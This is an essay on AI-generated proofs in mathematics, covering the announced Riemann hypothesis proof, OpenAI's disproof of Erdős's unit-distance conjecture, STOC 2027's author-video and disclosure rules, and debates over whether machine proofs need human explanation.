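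Repeated vanishing has no obvious meaning for the ordinary whole numbers. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift converts a highly symmetric function for one group of matrices into one for another group. For a sum over primes up to a million, the chain has about a thousand lifts. Maier wrote that nobody could explain the whole proof at the time, including Alpöge, who said he had not yet mastered large parts of it.

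Rubinstein has written the most detailed guide, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. It grew from 164 pages on November 21 to 265 the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the upper limit and reduces that limit to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but it proves none of the thirteen outright. A number theorist can therefore learn from it what the machine-written part has to achieve, but not yet why that part succeeds.

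Automatic maps of the archive are less informative. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* divides the argument into 14 components and links them to 107 places in the Lean code, which helps readers navigate it. The treemap uses a program to assign each file to an area of mathematics, but only about half of its labels match those a language model assigned after reading the files.

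*The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, November 29, 2026) extends the method to certain larger number systems, such as the one obtained by adding √2 to the fractions. It describes the central step as finding upper and lower bounds for a single determinant. The main terms agree, which leaves the one-sided estimate for primes. The paper takes three results from the literature, and its Lean proof covers only the deduction from them. The paper is good evidence that the method can be adapted, but weaker evidence that people understand it, since Axiom specializes in AI mathematics.

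The shortened proof is easier to study, but when it appeared, no mathematician had read it in full and no paper accompanied it.

### Whether certainty can come before explanation

David Bessis argues that proofs nobody understands miss most of the point of mathematics. He wrote *The fall of the theorem economy* before these three proofs existed, so his argument is about machine-written mathematics in general. He says mathematicians have long rewarded people for proving theorems, even though much of the value lay in the concepts that made the proofs possible. This worked because solving a famous problem almost always required a new concept that others could use. A machine can now produce the theorem without such a concept. Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding."

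Like Emily Riehl, Bessis thinks mistakes in human proofs usually do little harm, because the authors understood what they were doing. A formal proof avoids such mistakes, but by his standard it contributes little if nobody can learn from it.

Hales instead values the consistency of mathematics and its reliability "in support of science and civilization". On this view, a certificate is valuable even before anyone can explain the proof. The Riemann hypothesis is a strong example, because thousands of published results assumed it. Those that needed only the versions Alpöge proved became theorems as soon as his proof was certain, and their authors can use them without knowing anything about theta lifts.

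Certainty that a proof is correct also helps its readers, as another announcement on the same day shows. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on it, but within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in the draft, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Someone who spends a year on Alpöge's proof at least knows that the theorem is true and that every step in the Lean files is valid.

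The case for putting certainty first is weaker for Navier–Stokes. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that a solution would be intellectually interesting but would not transform weather forecasting or climate modelling. He had hoped AI would help solve the problem in a way that prepared the next round of progress. He worried that a mainly AI-generated solution would instead spoil the problem as a source of new ideas. The readable paper on fluids without viscosity suggests this can be avoided, at least when mathematicians stay involved and take time over the writing.

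Explanations can follow later, but only if someone wants to write them. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas of the Riemann proof to take years. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk, without writing down the proof, and hoped that a younger mathematician would develop it. But he wrote that by claiming the result, he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

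## Making people explain machine proofs: the unit-distance paper and STOC 2027

Mathematicians wrote an explanation of one of OpenAI's earlier results almost at once. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians from outside the company had already studied the argument privately. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a few-page version of the proof, followed by each author's comments.

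### Counting points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, since the diagonals are too long. Squashing the square into a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles gives five.

For large n, Erdős used a square grid. If adjacent grid points are 1/5 apart, a point in the middle is at distance 1 from 12 others, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². One can reach them by taking five steps in one direction, or three steps in one direction and four in the other. Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more points at distance 1, but they need larger grids, and the number of these points grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved the best known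 upper bound, about n^(4/3) pairs, in 1984.

OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs of points at distance 1, for some fixed δ above 0 and arbitrarily large n. The construction starts in a space of many dimensions. A simple example uses d arrows of length 1 in different directions and the 2ᵈ points reached by adding up some of them. These points form a d-dimensional cube flattened onto the plane. Adding or removing one arrow moves a point by exactly 1, so every point has d neighbours. The flattened cube has fewer unit distances than Erdős's grid, because the number of points grows exponentially with d while the number of neighbours per point grows only linearly. Arrangements of n = 100ᵈ points with 2ᵈ neighbours each would disprove the conjecture, because each point would have about n^0.15 neighbours.

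The model got this exponential growth from number theory. A complex number of absolute value 1 represents a step of length 1, and factoring primes gives such numbers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by its mirror image gives (3 + 4i)/5, the grid's step of three across and four up. Erdős's grid in effect uses more and more primes in this one number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. In a suitable system of dimension 2d, the prime 101 splits into d pairs of mirror-image factors, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2ᵈ combinations.

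Some combinations don't correspond to any number in the system, and losing them could cancel the gain. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives an infinite sequence of systems in which the losses stay too small to cancel the gain.

### What the readers changed

The original proof was fairly readable. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, found it "quite well written up". OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt, another of the nine, to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct.

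The group still found ways to simplify it. The model's argument had to control many primes at once. Will Sawin noticed that one prime is enough if the construction uses high powers of its factors, so that each pair gives many choices instead of two. The original also built its number systems in steps of degree 3, while the new version uses steps of degree 2, which are easier to write down. Why the model used degree 3 isn't clear from its working.

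This simpler proof gives a δ of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised it to 0.014 by sharpening every step. For n^δ to double, n must grow by a factor of about 2 × 10²¹ with Sawin's value, compared with a factor that has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits with the smaller one. Sawin thinks his exponent is still far from the best possible. His paper is roughly as long as OpenAI's and longer than the joint version, so the joint version is the better place to start for a reader who wants the idea. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a MathOverflow discussion of the exponent that began the day after OpenAI's announcement.

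Sawin also explains why specialists had missed the construction. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and let the set of points grow. Every such system gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and had thought of letting the dimension grow, but he found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Sawin describes serious obstacles to using the method in three dimensions, or for Erdős's related question about how few different distances n points can have. The proof is valid without these explanations, but they help anyone deciding where to try the idea next.

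Timothy Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. His hints for the unit-distance proof are to look for a counterexample, to generalize Erdős's grid, and to try number systems of increasing dimension while keeping the primes small. Sawin, who suggested the last hint, thought it would help a great deal but probably not reduce the rest to an exercise. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short.

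The joint paper also credits earlier work that OpenAI's paper left out. It traces one step to an idea that Ellenberg and Venkatesh recorded, and the control of the primes to work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that if a human omitted such references, colleagues would assume that the author didn't know the earlier work. That assumption doesn't hold for a model, which is in some sense familiar with all of it.

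Experts had read the proof and accepted the result before it was formalized in Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal proof of 14,831 lines that assumes two earlier theorems. The team compared the statements of these theorems with their sources by hand. Another formal proof, of about 33,000 lines, assumes the same two theorems.

Few machine proofs are as easy to explain as the unit-distance proof. The problem was famous, the argument was short, and number theorists knew its tools. Victor Wang writes that people might have been less willing to spend time checking the simplified version if it had been a bit longer.

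### A talk for every paper

Conference organizers can't count on nine volunteers for each submission. STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. The 99-member program committee worried about the number of submissions, their quality, and talks by speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own papers.

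STOC 2027 allows each person to appear on at most five submissions. All listed authors must be human, and both their names and the papers are public. Authors must disclose any substantial use of AI and present the main ideas clearly in roughly the first twelve pages. The committee may reject a paper without a full review if its exposition is too hard to follow.

The most unusual requirement is a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the hardest steps. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the speaker must be visible and the talk can't be AI-generated, though AI may help with the slides and organization. The video may not correct an error or supply a proof missing from the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the mathematics. A paper with no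 video by November 16 counted as withdrawn.

The public list of STOC submissions contained 1,665 papers before that deadline, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. The total exceeded that range despite the limit of five per person. The limit may still have reduced submissions, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. It can't do much about newcomers who each submit one paper, and AI makes it easier for them to write one.

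A video gives reviewers some evidence of whether an author understands the work. Someone presenting the unit-distance proof should be able to explain why the number system has to keep growing and what goes wrong if it stays fixed. An author who has only skimmed a model's output may read out definitions and rush through that point, much as the hardest step is often rushed in machine-written proofs.

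But an author can rehearse a good explanation without understanding it, and viewers can't question a recorded speaker. A reviewer who could ask whether the same method works in three dimensions would learn more from the answer than from another ten minutes of prepared talk. Reviewers could also wrongly doubt authors who understand their work but speak badly, particularly in a second language. A talk is also weak evidence that a proof is correct, since an author who believes a false proof can explain it very well.

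Watching all 1,665 talks, at 25 minutes each, would take about 690 hours, or seven hours per committee member even if only one member watches each talk. The rules therefore make most sense if reviewers turn to the video when they are stuck or suspicious, which is how the committee describes its use. Authors will learn the decisions on February 1, 2027, so it is too early to know how well this works.

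### Disclosure, and credit for explaining

While STOC's rules apply to one conference, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, addresses the whole profession. It asks authors to disclose, in a section of each paper, which tools and computing resources they used. Under the declaration, human authors remain responsible for the correctness of the arguments and for complete, accurate citations. If they can't find a satisfactory source for an idea, they should say so in the paper. This rule is relevant to the difficulty Wood describes, since a person who publishes a model's argument may be unable to tell where it came from.

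Disclosure doesn't make a proof easier to read. The declaration also suggests that mathematical organizations might require people to describe the central arguments that automated tools produce. The nine mathematicians voluntarily wrote roughly what such a rule would require.

In *ProofForum* (2026), Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, proposes to reward that work. He has set up an open website where people can post machine-written proofs, and others can find gaps, identify earlier results or simplify the arguments. Each contribution would be visible. He argues, for example, that a mathematician who turns fifty pages of machine output into five clear ones has made a real intellectual contribution and should get credit for it. He calls this work "humanization".

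Trombetti has posted machine-written solutions to open problems in group theory without checking every detail himself. Lean users had complained that amateurs who did something similar on their forum were leaving the checking to other people. Readers of ProofForum at least know that they are getting machine-written proofs that may not be fully checked, but the site still depends on finding enough readers.

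### Technical debt and the record of a search

Programmers use "technical debt" for the extra work that a quick, messy solution leaves for later. Henry Cohn applies the term to AI-generated mathematics. He argues that even a beautifully explained solution is only a small part of a field's progress, because other people still have to master it, and that an impenetrable one is "barely progress at all". Human proofs often start out messy too, but mathematicians try to clean them up.

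His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of a, b and a + b. Cohn supposes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid. Even so, it has had far less influence than one would expect, because most mathematicians have not been able to understand it. The comparison with machine proofs isn't exact, because mathematicians also doubt that Mochizuki's proof is correct, and a Lean certificate would remove that doubt. But the certificate would not give them an argument they could use elsewhere, which is the part of the debt Cohn cares about most.

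In the forum thread that Buzzard opened in 2025, Terence Tao said that a human's search for a proof shapes the finished text, including the order of the argument and changes from the usual notation. This suggests why machine proofs may leave more of the explaining undone.

Eric Vergo, an engineer who had left Apple to pursue mathematics, replied that computers can store every attempt, whereas people forget and wipe their chalkboards. Tao partly agreed, saying that in his work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by generating and testing variations, the intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than the results. Timothy Chow objected that a record of every mistake can make an exposition harder to follow.

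Vergo's own experiment supports Chow, because he couldn't explain a proof even with a complete record of how it was produced. In about 100 hours, he had Claude Code write more than 3,000 lines of Lean on a known fact about Chebyshev polynomials, and he published the full chat history. The code compiled, but Vergo wrote that he did not understand some of the statements and techniques, and that he wasn't qualified to judge whether the proof was legitimate.

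Such a record was more useful to experts. Alon and colleagues had access to the unit-distance model's working. Shankar reports that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, tried ideas from many areas, and worked quite methodically once it reached the crucial one. This tells readers how someone might have found the proof. OpenAI published "reasoning walkthroughs" alongside its ten results in August, so it has begun to supply some of this material itself.

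### Who has time to explain

The main objection to asking for explanations is the amount of work they would require from mathematicians. Nine mathematicians worked on one unit-distance paper. At that rate, explaining the 372 results that OpenAI released in October would take about 3,350 individual contributions. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, puts the number of academic research mathematicians in the US at roughly 8,000. Most of the results would need fewer than nine readers, but finding those readers would be harder.

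In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing it, which depends on a limited supply of attention. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) say that releasing manuscripts on this scale guarantees that the supply will run out before readers have separated the good from the bad. That claim is too strong, since experts reached the most important October results within weeks, but it may well be right for the less famous ones.

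András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the priority should instead be enlarging public knowledge and understanding of mathematics, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. On this view, mathematicians should preserve their ability to understand mathematics, but they have no reason to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. This is compatible with most of what Cohn wants. Cohn was glad when Maryna Viazovska solved a problem he had worked on for years, because her solution gave him new things to do.

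Explaining machine proofs would take people much less work if models wrote good explanations. The evidence that they can is mixed so far. The unit-distance paper shows that a machine proof can be readable from the start, although people helped with the writing and the argument was short. But even the best system in First Proof's third round often scored badly for exposition, and Claude's explanations helped David Harvey through only a small part of the multiplication paper. In September, Cohn judged that models were much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions to people. This could change soon, because models are improving quickly and developers can also train them to explain proofs.

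Readers would still have work to do even with an excellent machine-written exposition, because Cohn argues that nobody comes to understand anything deeply by passively absorbing it. Emily Riehl suggested in the forum thread that, as writing gets easier, authors should take over more of the work from readers. They could formalize the most delicate steps and use the prose for the larger ideas. A good test of the result would be what readers can do afterwards. Sawin, for instance, could go through the unit-distance argument step by step, find where each estimate was wasteful, and get a much larger exponent.
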